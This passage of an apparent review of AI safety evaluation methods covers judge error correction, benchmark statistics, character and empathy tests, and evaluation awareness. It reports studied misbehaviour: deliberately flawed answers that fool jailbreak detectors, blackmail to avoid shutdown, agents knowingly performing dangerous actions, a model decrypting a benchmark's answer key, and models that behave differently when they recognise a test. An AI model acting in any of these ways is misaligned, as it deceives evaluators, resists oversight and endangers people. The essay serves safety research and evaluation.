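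*Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (Panfilov, Kortukov et al., 2025) found that some models also respond to malicious requests with answers that sound dangerous but contain subtle errors that make them useless. These answers fooled every output-only jailbreak detector the researchers tried, and more capable models were better at this. The attack success rate then overstates the harm and does not show that the model is deceiving its user. Simple classifiers that read the model's internal states could reliably detect the deception, which supports the internal view's claim that output alone can leave out something important.

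### Correcting for the judge

When people have labelled a sample of the answers, evaluators can correct for a judge's errors. Chouldechova and colleagues give the relation:

reported rate = hit rate × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

The hit rate is the share of successful attacks that the judge counts as successes, and the false-alarm rate is the share of failed attacks that it counts as successes. Suppose two models both have a true attack success rate of 50%. The judge has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 30% on the first model's answers, and rates of 76% and 16% on the second's. It is right 80% of the time about both models, but it reports attack success rates of 60% for the first and 46% for the second, so a reader would wrongly conclude that the second is safer.

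Rearranging the formula recovers the truth:

true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) / (hit rate − false-alarm rate)

This gives 50% for both models. Gao and Schwinn and colleagues use a simpler correction, multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision. This removes the false alarms but ignores the successes the judge missed, so it would give 45% for the first model. The full correction needs the judge's hit and false-alarm rates for each model separately, which few studies report.

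### What a clean sheet is worth

Suppose the judge is accurate and the testers find no harmful answers. Kaur works out how reassuring this result should be.

Let p1 be the rate of harmful answers from a model that is too dangerous to release, and p0 the lower rate from an acceptable one. The dangerous model gives a harmless answer to one prompt with probability 1 − p1. If its answers to n prompts are independent, it gets through all of them with probability (1 − p1)^n, and the acceptable model does so with probability (1 − p0)^n. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio:

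P(clean sheet | dangerous) / P(clean sheet | acceptable) = [(1 − p1) / (1 − p0)]^n

The dangerous model is in the numerator, so a ratio near 0 is strong evidence of safety and a ratio of 1 is no evidence. The table uses 520 prompts, the number in the popular benchmark AdvBench, and compares each harm rate with a rate half as high.

| Harm rates compared | Ratio after 520 clean prompts | Clean prompts needed for a ratio of 0.1 |
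|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 0.07 | 458 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 0.77 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 0.97 | 46,049 |

After seeing no harmful answers in 520, an observer who started out undecided between the first pair of rates would be about 7% confident that the model is the dangerous one. With the second pair, the observer would still be about 44% confident. At a rate of 0.1%, even a dangerous model would give only about 0.5 harmful answers on average in 520, so finding none is not very surprising.

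Kaur uses this result to defend benchmarks against critics who consider them nearly worthless. For common harms, a modest test is informative. If a model gives harmful answers 1% of the time, 299 independent prompts are enough to bring its chance of giving no harmful answers below 5%, and seven of the eight test suites in the paper are at least that large. One harmful answer among 520 would even favour the lower rate in the first row, 0.5%, over 1%, since a 1% rate predicts about five harmful answers and a 0.5% rate predicts between two and three.

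Developers can also report an upper limit on the harm rate when a test finds no harmful answers. With none in 520 independent prompts, the 95% upper limit is 0.57%, or about one in 174. That may be low enough to act on for insults or bad medical advice, but it is far too high for help with a weapon that could kill thousands, and much larger benchmarks soon become impractical. Nobody knows the true rates for most such harms, so the calculation can't show which are too rare to detect with a practical number of prompts.

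A test that finds no harmful answers is much weaker evidence of safety when the judge is inaccurate. The second-worst LLM judge in Gao's comparison caught only about 17% of harmful answers. With that judge, true harm rates of 1% and 0.5% would be measured as about 0.17% and 0.09%. The likelihood ratio between the two rates after 520 prompts with no detected harm would then be about 0.64, compared with 0.07 for a judge that caught every harmful answer.

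A lack of independence between prompts has the same effect. Benchmark writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. A standard adjustment divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between answers to them. With 25 prompts per template, even a weak correlation of 0.1 reduces 520 prompts to the equivalent of about 153 independent ones and raises the ratio from 0.07 to roughly 0.46. Kaur warns that this adjustment is only an approximation.

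### Discrimination matters more than success

The same reasoning applies to skilled testers who adapt as they go, but each trial is a whole campaign. An expert who sends 100 prompts, each based on the last reply, has run one trial, not 100. In the formula, p1 becomes the probability that a campaign succeeds against a dangerous model, and p0 the probability that it succeeds against an acceptable one.

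A red-team campaign might break 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails to break a model, the likelihood ratio of dangerous to acceptable is 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. Kaur calculates that a benchmark comparing harm rates of 0.1% and 0.05% would need about 4,400 prompts without a harmful response to provide as much evidence.

Another campaign also breaks 90% of dangerous models, but it breaks 85% of acceptable ones. Its failure to break a model gives a ratio of 0.1/0.15, or 0.67, which is weak evidence that the model is acceptable. If it broke 90% of both, its failure would be no evidence. All three campaigns have the same success rate against dangerous models, so a developer who reports only that rate leaves out the success rate against acceptable models, which a reader needs to interpret a pass. These probabilities are invented, and for real campaigns they are hard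 to find.

To estimate p1, testers can run the campaign against a reference model they know has the dangerous ability or behaviour. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish how often their tests catch them. Estimating p0 is harder, because it requires a model that everyone accepts is safe enough. The reference model must also behave like the model under test. If the model under test recognises the evaluation and behaves better because of it, the campaign will be less likely to catch it than the reference results suggest.

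## Character, empathy and moral competence

Red-team testers look for particular harmful answers. Developers also want to know how a model generally behaves, because it will be used in situations that nobody thought to test. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, for example, describes how the model should act and why. Words such as "honest" and "kind" describe *dispositions*, which are tendencies to behave in a certain way across many situations. A model can act honestly on a test without having an honest disposition, so an evaluator has to check whether the same behaviour appears when the situation changes.

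### Personality questionnaires

The quickest way to assess a model's personality is to give it a questionnaire written for people. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) checked whether the answers predict what the model does. They used one questionnaire on the Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) and another on self-regulation, the ability to control impulses and work towards goals.

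The team first compared six open models before and after post-training. After post-training, the models described themselves as more open, more agreeable and less neurotic, and most of their answers varied less from run to run. Their self-reported traits also correlated more as they do in people, with higher self-regulation accompanying higher conscientiousness and lower neuroticism. A psychologist who saw only these answers might conclude that post-training had given the models a personality.

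The researchers then gave 12 post-trained models tasks adapted from psychology. One measured risk-taking by having the model choose how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that some would win points and others would lose them. The other tasks measured associations between social groups and words such as "good" and "bad", how well a model's confidence matched its accuracy, and whether it changed its answer to a moral dilemma when a user disagreed. Studies of people had already linked most of these behaviours to particular traits. People with more self-regulation, for example, tend to take fewer risks.

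About 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Chance alone would make about 5% significant by the usual standard, so the questionnaires may have measured something. But only 52% of the significant links ran in the same direction as in people, when chance would give 50%, so human research was no guide to what an answer implied about a model's behaviour. The larger models did somewhat better, but only Qwen3 235B, which matched the human direction 82% of the time, clearly beat chance.

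One weakness of this comparison is that human studies test whether people who differ in a trait also behave differently, while much of this analysis looked for links between self-descriptions and behaviour across repeated runs of the same model. If a model describes itself in nearly the same way every time, there is little variation to relate to its behaviour.

Another experiment avoids the problem by deliberately changing the self-descriptions. Han and colleagues told the models to be agreeable, using three styles of prompt, and then tried to predict from the results which runs had included that instruction. A rise of one standard deviation in self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that the instruction was present by about 37 to 81, depending on the style. The same rise in sycophantic behaviour multiplied the odds by only 0.95 to 1.4. Giving the models a persona with strong self-regulation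 also changed their questionnaire answers but had no reliable effect on the card game.

A company that checked its persona prompt with a questionnaire would therefore have been misled. Jung and colleagues found a similar problem with questionnaires on sexism and racism. Models could still have stable dispositions despite these results, because a model might play cards cautiously every time and still describe itself wrongly, as people sometimes do. Han and colleagues also left out reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, so newer models might do better.

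### Empathy in the eyes of a reader

Empathy can mean feeling concern for someone or giving them support that helps. Many tests of empathy in models measure whether a reply seems empathetic to a reader, which is not a direct measure of either.

*HEART* (2026) compares people and models in this way. It uses 300 written conversations in which someone seeks emotional support, such as a student overwhelmed with work or an exhausted parent. For each conversation, 16 models and three people from a pool of 12 wrote the supporter's next message. Raters then saw pairs of these messages, without knowing who had written them, and chose the one that continued the conversation more naturally and empathetically. When one message was from a model and the other from a person, raters preferred the model's 46.8% of the time and the person's 35.8%, with ties in the rest.

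Eight models ranked above the best human entry. GPT-5 came first, 102 points ahead of that entry, which by the chess-style rating formula means it would win about 64% of their comparisons. But the size of the lead depends heavily on which people the models are compared with. The messages from the original data set, also written by people, came last, well below every model. Using those as the human standard would have made the models' lead much larger.

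People still had an advantage in the 20 conversations where the person seeking help resisted or pushed back and a friendly tone was not enough. Human writers were better at naming the tension, changing their tone and offering another way to look at the problem, while the models tended to apply one template fluently. This fits the idea that models reproduce the form of empathy more faithfully than its function. However, the sample is small, and the people seeking help never answered the new messages, so nobody knows which messages would have helped them more.

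The benchmark also used LLM judges, which agreed with human raters 78.7% of the time, almost as often as the raters agreed with each other (79.5%). On conversations where the raters were divided, the judges' agreement with them fell to 61.3%. When judges and raters disagreed, the judges more often favoured warm sentences that would fit almost any conversation, such as saying sorry that the person feels this way. Rewarding a model for high scores from these judges could lead it to produce more of these generic sentences.

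How much imitation matters here depends on the target property. If a company wants messages that readers find supportive, HEART measures that almost directly, and it makes no difference how the model produces them. If the target is felt concern, a high rating is very weak evidence, because models learn from human text which expressions of concern people find convincing. *HEART* makes no claim about feelings and defines its subject as observable behaviour. If the target is useful support, testing it requires measuring whether the reply was good for the recipient.

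### Empathy and safety in a crisis

Useful support includes noticing when someone is in danger. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o, and thousands of users protested that the newer models had lost their empathy. In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) compared GPT-4o with two later OpenAI models, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, in 14 scripted conversations. A clinical psychologist wrote the user's side of each, on subjects such as grief, panic attacks and suicidal thoughts. Each model went through each conversation five times, and an LLM judge scored all 2,100 replies from 1 to 10 on six measures. Four of these measures appear here, along with the weighted total of all six.

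| Measure | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Crisis detection | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Advice safety | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |
| Boundary safety | 9.91 | 9.83 | 9.89 |
| Weighted total | 9.07 | 9.14 | 9.20 |

The models' empathy scores did not differ significantly. The later models were better at recognising a crisis but more likely to give advice that should have come from a professional. In a conversation with a child who was self-harming, GPT-4o scored 3.6 for crisis detection during the early disclosures, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8. In a conversation about panic attacks, GPT-4o scored 9.68 for the safety of its advice and GPT-5-mini scored 7.64.

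The weighted total hides this trade-off. Crisis detection counts for 30% of the total and advice safety for 20%, so between GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini the change in crisis detection added about 0.24 points and the change in advice safety subtracted about 0.08. The two totals were close enough that the difference could be due to chance. Pulipaka and colleagues' FIGS scores warmth separately from sycophancy for a similar reason.

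Keeman and Keeman's data don't establish their conclusion that users mistook a change in safety for a loss of empathy. The median empathy score was 9 out of 10 for all three models, so the scale had little room to show a difference that users could feel. An LLM judge may also give full marks for the generic warmth that people in the HEART comparisons liked less. The users may have felt the loss of a particular tone, which the test did not measure. The crisis detection results are more useful because they show that three models with nearly the same empathy score can differ in whether they detect that a child is in danger.

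### The facsimile problem

A model can give moral advice that people admire without basing it on morally relevant considerations. In a February 2026 article in Nature, Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and other researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities named the *facsimile problem*, the difficulty of telling moral reasoning from imitation of its form.

The philosopher Joshua May and his co-authors apply the distinction between competence and performance to morality. Moral performance means producing morally appropriate answers, while moral competence means producing them because of morally relevant considerations. May told UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news site, that many people now prefer an AI's ethical reasoning to that of the New York Times's ethics column. He regards this as evidence of performance and doesn't think current systems are morally competent, though he allows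 that future ones might be.

Haas and colleagues call for two kinds of test. An adversarial test is designed to make an imitator fail, for example by posing a dilemma that cannot have appeared in any model's training text. One of their dilemmas involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother. A confirmatory test looks for evidence that the right considerations produced the answer. An evaluator can do both by changing one detail of a case at a time. For example, a lie to one's spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if it protects a surprise party, so adding the party should change the verdict, while moving the lie from Monday to Tuesday should not.

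An evaluator needs to test both changes that should alter a moral verdict and changes that should not. A program that condemned every lie would give the same verdict whatever the day of the week, and one that answered at random would often change its verdict when the lie was told to keep a surprise party secret. Neither program would pass both kinds of test for long.

The article raises two further difficulties, that a moral verdict can depend on many features of a situation at once and that moral standards differ between cultures. Clever question design cannot remove the second difficulty. UAB Reporter quotes the article's suggestion of a global initiative to write tests for particular cultures.

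*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025), an earlier pair of experiments, shows how much an easy test can overstate a model's ability. The researchers took 12 short moral stories from published research and collected answers from six models and from ordinary people. Another 590 people then compared the answers in pairs, judging which was better at identifying the morally important features, weighing them, giving reasons, reaching a clear conclusion and noting missing information. No model's answers were rated significantly worse than the human answers on any of these criteria, even though the researchers had picked the best human answer to each story.

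For a second experiment, the team wrote new stories that mixed irrelevant details with the important ones. Several models now did significantly worse than people at picking out what mattered. In the published stories, the writers had already left out nearly everything unimportant. The models may have struggled with the new stories because of the added clutter or because they had never seen them before, since the experiment changed both at once. The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, and later ones may do better.

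### Has the evidence against models been overstated?

*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) argues that a model can also fail a moral test it has the ability to pass. The paper re-examines MoReBench, a set of moral dilemmas for which philosophers wrote marking schemes of 10 to 30 points each. An LLM judge checks how many of those points a model's answer covers. Leading models had covered only about 60% to 75%, which looked like a weakness in their reasoning.

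But the philosophers had listed everything that a good answer should consider, while the models had just answered. When Zhu and Lazar asked three leading models to write marking schemes too, these covered 84% to 89% of the philosophers' points, compared with 68% to 72% for the same models' ordinary answers.

Some of the philosophers' rubrics were also flawed. MoReBench requires criteria general enough to apply to different reasonable answers, but 44% of the human-written rubrics did not meet that requirement. Rewriting them raised the models' scores by an average of 18.4 points.

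This is good evidence that the original scores were too low, but much weaker evidence that the models reason well about morality, because small, old models did almost as well on the new task. When writing a marking scheme, Llama 3.2 3B covered 81% of the philosophers' points and Llama 3.1 8B covered 86%, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro. If models of such different ability score nearly the same, the task probably tests whether a model can recall the considerations that ethicists usually mention, which an imitator trained on enough ethics writing could do.

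Zhu and Lazar also counted the points that only the models or only the philosophers had listed, and the models had 2.26 times as many. This may understate the models' lead, because the cases were chosen for having the most points that seemed unique to the philosophers. But GPT-5.4 helped to decide which points were unique, and its own lists had the largest lead, with 4.44 times as many unique points as the philosophers'. A longer list is also not necessarily a better analysis. Zhu and Lazar accept that listing considerations mainly shows knowledge, and that organising them into a sound answer is a separate skill.

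### Good arguments, unstable decisions

One way to test that second skill is to question the model about its argument. Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, gave nine leading models 200 dilemmas with no agreed answer. An LLM judge identified the type of argument each model had used and asked the questions that type invites. For instance, a model that argued from consequences might be asked why it expected them. Two LLM judges then scored whether each model's claims were reasonable, relevant to the conclusion and sufficient to support it.

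This evaluation works like Turing's oral examination, and the examiner doesn't need to know the right verdict. A utilitarian and someone who believes in strict moral rules can both do well. The models scored well above the minimum on every measure, and their most common failing was giving too little support for a conclusion.

Henselmans and colleagues expect an imitator to fail when someone challenges the individual steps of its argument. Such questioning would catch a system that had memorised a speech, but it may not catch a trained model, because models learn from human text how people defend their positions, and a good barrister can defend a view they don't hold.

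The researchers also compared the reasoning that a model wrote before its verdict with the justification it gave afterwards. For every model they could compare, the reasoning and the justification used different types of argument on at least 20% of the dilemmas. If a model defends a decision on grounds other than those it used to decide, its defence is a poor guide to what it will do next time. Some of these mismatches may be errors, because a single judge had to name one main type of argument for each text. The researchers could read only a summary of Claude's and Gemini's reasoning.

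In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026), the same three researchers then studied decisions instead of arguments. Nine leading models acted as agents in three simulated jobs. In one, an agent monitoring an industrial site detects a chemical leak. An engineer asks it to enter a code that will stop the spill, but its instructions forbid this without a manager's approval. Both choices are defensible, so the researchers didn't mark either as wrong.

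They tested only whether each model's choices were coherent. A model should make the same choice when only the wording changes. Its choice may change as the stakes rise, but it shouldn't keep switching back and forth. It also shouldn't choose as if at random or pick an option that everyone involved considers worse. The team wrote each scenario in five wordings and at five levels of seriousness, and ran each combination 100 times. In further runs, they added information that settled which choice was better.

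No model met these conditions in all three jobs, and doing well in one did not predict doing well in another. In the most extreme case, rewording a scenario changed how often a model took an action by 99 percentage points. Random variation cannot explain that, since with 100 runs the standard error of each rate is at most 5 points. Indecision cannot explain it either, because the model nearly always made the same choice under each wording, while an undecided model would have chosen each option about half the time.

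Libert and colleagues go too far when they conclude that current agents are not yet the kind of thing that alignment can meaningfully apply to. They deliberately chose dilemmas with a strong case on each side, where small influences matter most, and the 99-point shift was the largest, not a typical one. They also had no human participants, so we don't know how consistent people would be. But a company that tested its agent with one wording of the chemical leak dilemma could have seen near-perfect consistency and been completely wrong about how the agent would behave with another.

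The two studies show that an evaluator can't use the quality of a model's arguments to measure how stable its decisions are. The studies used different dilemmas, so they don't show that a model argued well and acted inconsistently in the same case.

### Training on the test, or on the reasons

A developer who could build a model that passes a test of character without having the character could measure how little passing proves. Anthropic came close to doing this while trying to fix a real problem. In 2025, it had put models in fictional situations where they could protect themselves or their goals by behaving badly. In one, a model learns that an engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair, and it can blackmail him. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (2026), Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail up to 96% of the time.

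The longer version of *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to train this behaviour out. The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, which finished pretraining before Anthropic published the scenarios, so its pretraining data could not have described them. The test tempted the model to commit blackmail, sabotage research and frame someone for a crime. Training text is measured in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

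| Extra training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Resisting similar temptations | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Resisting them and explaining why | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More of the same, with explanations | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advising users on ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The team first generated thousands of situations like those in the test and trained the model on examples in which it behaved well, but this helped surprisingly little. Training on examples that also discussed the ethics of the choice worked much better.

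In the last row's examples, the user rather than the model faced a dilemma, such as whether to reach a reasonable goal by getting round some form of oversight, and the model gave thoughtful advice. These examples matched the best result from the test-like ones with about 1/28 as much text.

The models in the last two rows scored nearly the same on the test, but a separate automated audit, which covered a wider range of misbehaviour, distinguished them. Training on situations like the test did not improve results on the audit, while the model trained to give advice did best overall. Anthropic saw the same pattern in models it had released. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on test-like situations, almost never resorted to blackmail, but in very different situations it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Once a developer has trained on a test, passing it is only weak evidence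 of the wider trait. Kutasov and colleagues add that such training is risky because it makes the remaining problems harder to detect.

The team had Claude rewrite the advice in each example to fit the constitution more closely before training on it. Without that step, misbehaviour on the test rose from about 1% to 19%. The researchers take this as a sign that teaching a model why an action is right works better than only showing it the action. That is plausible, but the explanations were part of the text written for the user, so the experiment shows that training on them changed the model's behaviour, not that the model now acts for those reasons. Reasons were also not enough on their own. The 85 million tokens of test-like examples contained them too, yet training on those examples gave worse audit results than training on the advice.

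Documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems behaving well also helped. Together they cut one model's rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. A model might have learned to recite the constitution without following it, so the team checked whether models that remembered it better also behaved better, and they did. But the models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what "you" believe, and this gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. Claude Sonnet 4 also behaved worse in one scenario when the AI had a name other than Claude, so its good behaviour there depended partly on the role it was playing.

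Anthropic says every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. It also says its audits cannot rule out situations in which Claude would take catastrophic action on its own.

Training against a benchmark can sometimes improve behaviour beyond what that benchmark measures. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception and sycophancy, as measured by public benchmarks. The agents' best methods also improved results on a benchmark not used in training and in longer conversations designed to expose bad behaviour. The search optimised several benchmarks at once, which makes it harder for a method to succeed by learning the quirks of one.

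Anthropic's interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside models, are less optimistic about training in general. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The advice experiment is an encouraging exception, but Anthropic learned this only by testing the models in situations unlike those in their training.

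## Does behaviour on a test carry over to use?

Training Claude to behave well in situations like those in one test did little to improve its behaviour in very different situations. In many tests, a model says what it would do, whereas in ordinary use it may actually do it. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently as a result.

### Answering and acting

*Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) criticises safety tests that describe a situation in a few lines and ask the model how it would act or which action is right. In one such question, the model is babysitting and can either expose the child to something potentially lethal or keep the child safe and entertained. Choosing the safe option shows that the model can identify the answer people want.

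To treat such answers as evidence about an AI agent, an evaluator has to assume that a model's answers about a situation match what it will do there once it runs inside a scaffold. The two call this assumption *scaffold-generalization*. A scaffold is the software around a model that feeds it information, stores its notes and turns its text into actions, such as sending an email.

In their example, the model reads in a questionnaire that its developer will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and it answers yes or no. A real agent would have to work this out from lunch plans, a fire safety policy and a cheerful email about a new model. It would have no list of options, and it could carry out a harmful action through small steps that each look innocent. Its scaffold would also prompt it to plan, and it would see the result of each step and adjust.

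These differences make the assumption doubtful but don't prove it false. Answering a questionnaire about extraversion is also very different from attending a party, yet the answers can predict how people behave at one. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young acknowledge that the question is empirical and that their evidence is preliminary. They would accept a questionnaire if its answers were shown to match how agents behave. The personality questionnaires that Han and colleagues gave to language models failed a similar check.

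Researchers have also compared how models respond to the same requests in chat and when they can act. *Mind the GAP* (2026) cites an experiment in which a GPT-4o agent with a web browser pursued 98 of 100 harmful tasks after people reworded the prompts, although the model refused the same requests in chat. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) used 2,304 prompts and found that a model's refusal rate in chat poorly predicted how safely it acted. In some cases, models took the unsafe action for 66% of the requests they had refused in chat. In four of the five models, the internal signal behind refusals was weaker when the model was choosing an action. Restoring the signal reversed only a minority of the unsafe actions in four of the models, so the weaker signal does not fully explain those actions.

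### From chat to a robot arm

*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested instructions that are harmless in themselves but dangerous in a particular scene. In one task, someone asks a robot to light a candle whose wick is a few centimetres below a cotton curtain. In another, the two bottles for a laboratory solution contain bleach and hydrochloric acid, which release chlorine when mixed.

Each of the 11 tasks comes in six settings. The model may discuss an imagined robot in chat, answer as if it were the robot, or see a picture instead of a description. It may also write a plan in robot commands, give commands one at a time and read text reports of the results, or control a simulated arm through camera images. If the model declines, an operator objects up to three times without adding information about the hazard. Six models attempted each task ten times in each setting. The table shows how often they carried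 out the dangerous action. It omits the setting where the model answers as the robot, because the overall rate there was about the same as in ordinary chat.

| Model | Chat | Picture | Written plan | Commands, text reports | Simulated arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2% | 21% | 49% | 48% | 80% |
| Kimi K3 | 12% | 24% | 38% | 48% | 80% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 42% | 59% | 60% | 83% | 90% |
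| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1% | 10% | 7% | 10% | 1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4% | 9% | 5% | 8% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 25% | 21% | 31% | 28% | 23% |
| All models | 14% | 24% | 32% | 38% | 47% |

A buyer who saw only the chat results would have judged DeepSeek V4.1 Flash about as safe as the GPT models and much safer than Claude Fable 5.2. With the simulated robot arm, DeepSeek was unsafe more than three times as often as Fable. Unsafe behaviour rose between chat and the robot arm only in the three models whose parameters are public. The chat results predicted the robot results fairly well for the other three, but nobody could have told from the chat results alone which models these were.

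Ignorance explains only some of the failures. In 73% of the unsafe episodes, the model had flagged the hazard before acting. DeepSeek, for example, would have passed a written test on the hazard of pouring bleach into the acid. It noted that this would produce chlorine gas, decided to pour the bleach anyway and planned to mention the gas in its report.

Fable, by contrast, followed the original instruction in only 2 of 220 episodes when it gave commands step by step, but it gave in to the operator's pushback in 54 more. A test without pushback would have missed nearly all of these failures. The GPT models never gave in, but when giving commands they left 20% and 28% of the harmless versions of the tasks unfinished, so some of their safety may be general caution.

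Eleven tasks is a small sample, and the scoring differed between settings. An LLM judge scored the answers and plans, while the simulator recorded what the robot did. The settings also presented the hazard differently. DeepSeek never lit the candle in chat or when it read text reports, but lit it nine times out of ten when shown a picture and every time with the simulated arm. The reports gave the curtain's height above the candle, but a model has to judge it from an image. Part of the overall rise may therefore come from differences in how easy the danger was to see.

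### When a model recognises a test

A model has evaluation awareness, or recognises a test, if something in its output or internal states distinguishes tests from real use. This does not require consciousness. Volkswagen, for example, sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and cut pollution during them.

Language models can do more than detect a test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that the model recognised BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, and decrypted its answers. The score therefore partly measured how well the model could find an answer key.

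*The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Anthropic that looked in a model's internal states for signs that it recognised a test. The work found these signs in about 26% of problems in a programming benchmark and 16% of a test for destructive actions, but in under 1% of real conversations. The signs do not show that the model behaved differently, because a model could recognise a test and still act as it would elsewhere.

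Vishwarupe and colleagues therefore define their measure by behaviour:

evaluation differential = rate of a behaviour in test-like settings − its rate in settings like real use

The definition does not require the model to recognise that it is being tested, so a difference in behaviour counts whatever its cause. The differential is specific to each behaviour, so a model might have a large one for deception and none for arithmetic. Averaging more runs across both kinds of setting cannot reveal a differential. If half the settings are test-like and half are ordinary, a model that misbehaves in all the test-like ones and none of the ordinary ones has the same average as a model that misbehaves half the time in both.

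To estimate how much a model's behaviour differs between tests and ordinary use, an evaluator would write the same tasks in two forms, one that looks like a test and one that looks like ordinary use. People who don't know which form is which would try to tell them apart, to check that the forms differ. The evaluator would then give both forms to the same version of the model, score the responses by the same rule, and remove the telltale features one at a time to see which ones affect the model's behaviour.

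Even if behaviour on a test may not carry over to use, a developer can still claim that the model *can* do something, because one observed case is enough to prove it. The test is weaker evidence of how often the model does it in use. If the test is known to make a bad behaviour more common, the rate on the test is still an upper limit on the rate in use.

A behaviour can be rarer than a safety limit in tests but exceed that limit in use. In the paper's invented example, a model schemes (acts covertly against what its developers want) in 5% of test runs, and the limit is 10%. If the model schemes 20 percentage points less often in tests than in use, the differential (test rate minus rate in use) is −20 points, so the rate in use is 5 − (−20) = 25%, far above the limit.

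The subtraction is easy, but someone has to decide what counts as real use. Vishwarupe and colleagues warn that a developer who decides this alone could choose settings that flatter the model, so they want outsiders to be able to challenge the choice. Some test tasks have no counterpart in use, so their differential is unknown. The paper applies the method to published incidents without taking new measurements, so it does not show how well the method works in practice.

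### Detection, behaviour and format

Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, studied 37 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. They first asked the models to distinguish test conversations from real ones. The score was the chance that a model would rate a random test conversation as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. Twenty-four models beat chance, and the best scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in an earlier study.

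Much of this ability was a reaction to format. Real users sometimes write prompts that look like exam questions, and evaluators can write casual ones. When the researchers varied format and purpose independently, the best score fell to 0.622. Gemma 2 9B's score fell from 0.676 to 0.508, which is close to guessing.

They then studied behaviour by adding a sentence to 200 harmful requests. On average, 35 models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests, 13.2% of those with a warning that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% of those with a sentence describing the situation as real. Either sentence may simply have made the models more careful, so the drop after the grader warning does not show that they behave better for an examiner.

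The models that were best at spotting tests were the least affected by such framing, with a correlation of −0.79. If spotting a test changed a model's behaviour, those models would more likely be the most affected. Nayan and colleagues conclude that benchmarks overstate how safely models behave in use, but their experiments never observed models in use. The results do show that an evaluator cannot use a model's skill at detecting tests to predict how much its behaviour will change. The study did not cover the strongest current models, which may be different.

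### Conflicting results

Some experiments on stronger models have found that recognising a test makes them behave better. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that removing a model's awareness of a test increased covert harmful behaviour, and adding awareness reduced it. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the LessWrong writer peralice put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line reduced cheating by the older Fable 5.1 only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

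In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) report a gap in the other direction. As agents, all six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles worse in safety tests than in real use. Telling the models that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling them what the test was for did. A correct description moved their success rates in the opposite direction from an incorrect one.

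A model's belief about what a test is looking for may therefore matter more than whether it recognises that it is being tested. In one SayDo episode, DeepSeek suspected an evaluation and considered that the right answer might be to refuse. It then decided that the expected answer was probably to pour the bleach, and poured it. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) suggests that a model may also behave badly in tests because it detects that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

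If recognising a test makes some models more careful and others less, the average effect could be close to zero. That may be why Knecht and colleagues, cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), found little change in behaviour when reasoning models stated that they were being tested. Developers could help by reporting the direction of the effect. In 43% of transcripts, Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 found internal signs that awareness of a test had shaped a choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gave almost no estimate of whether those choices became better or worse.

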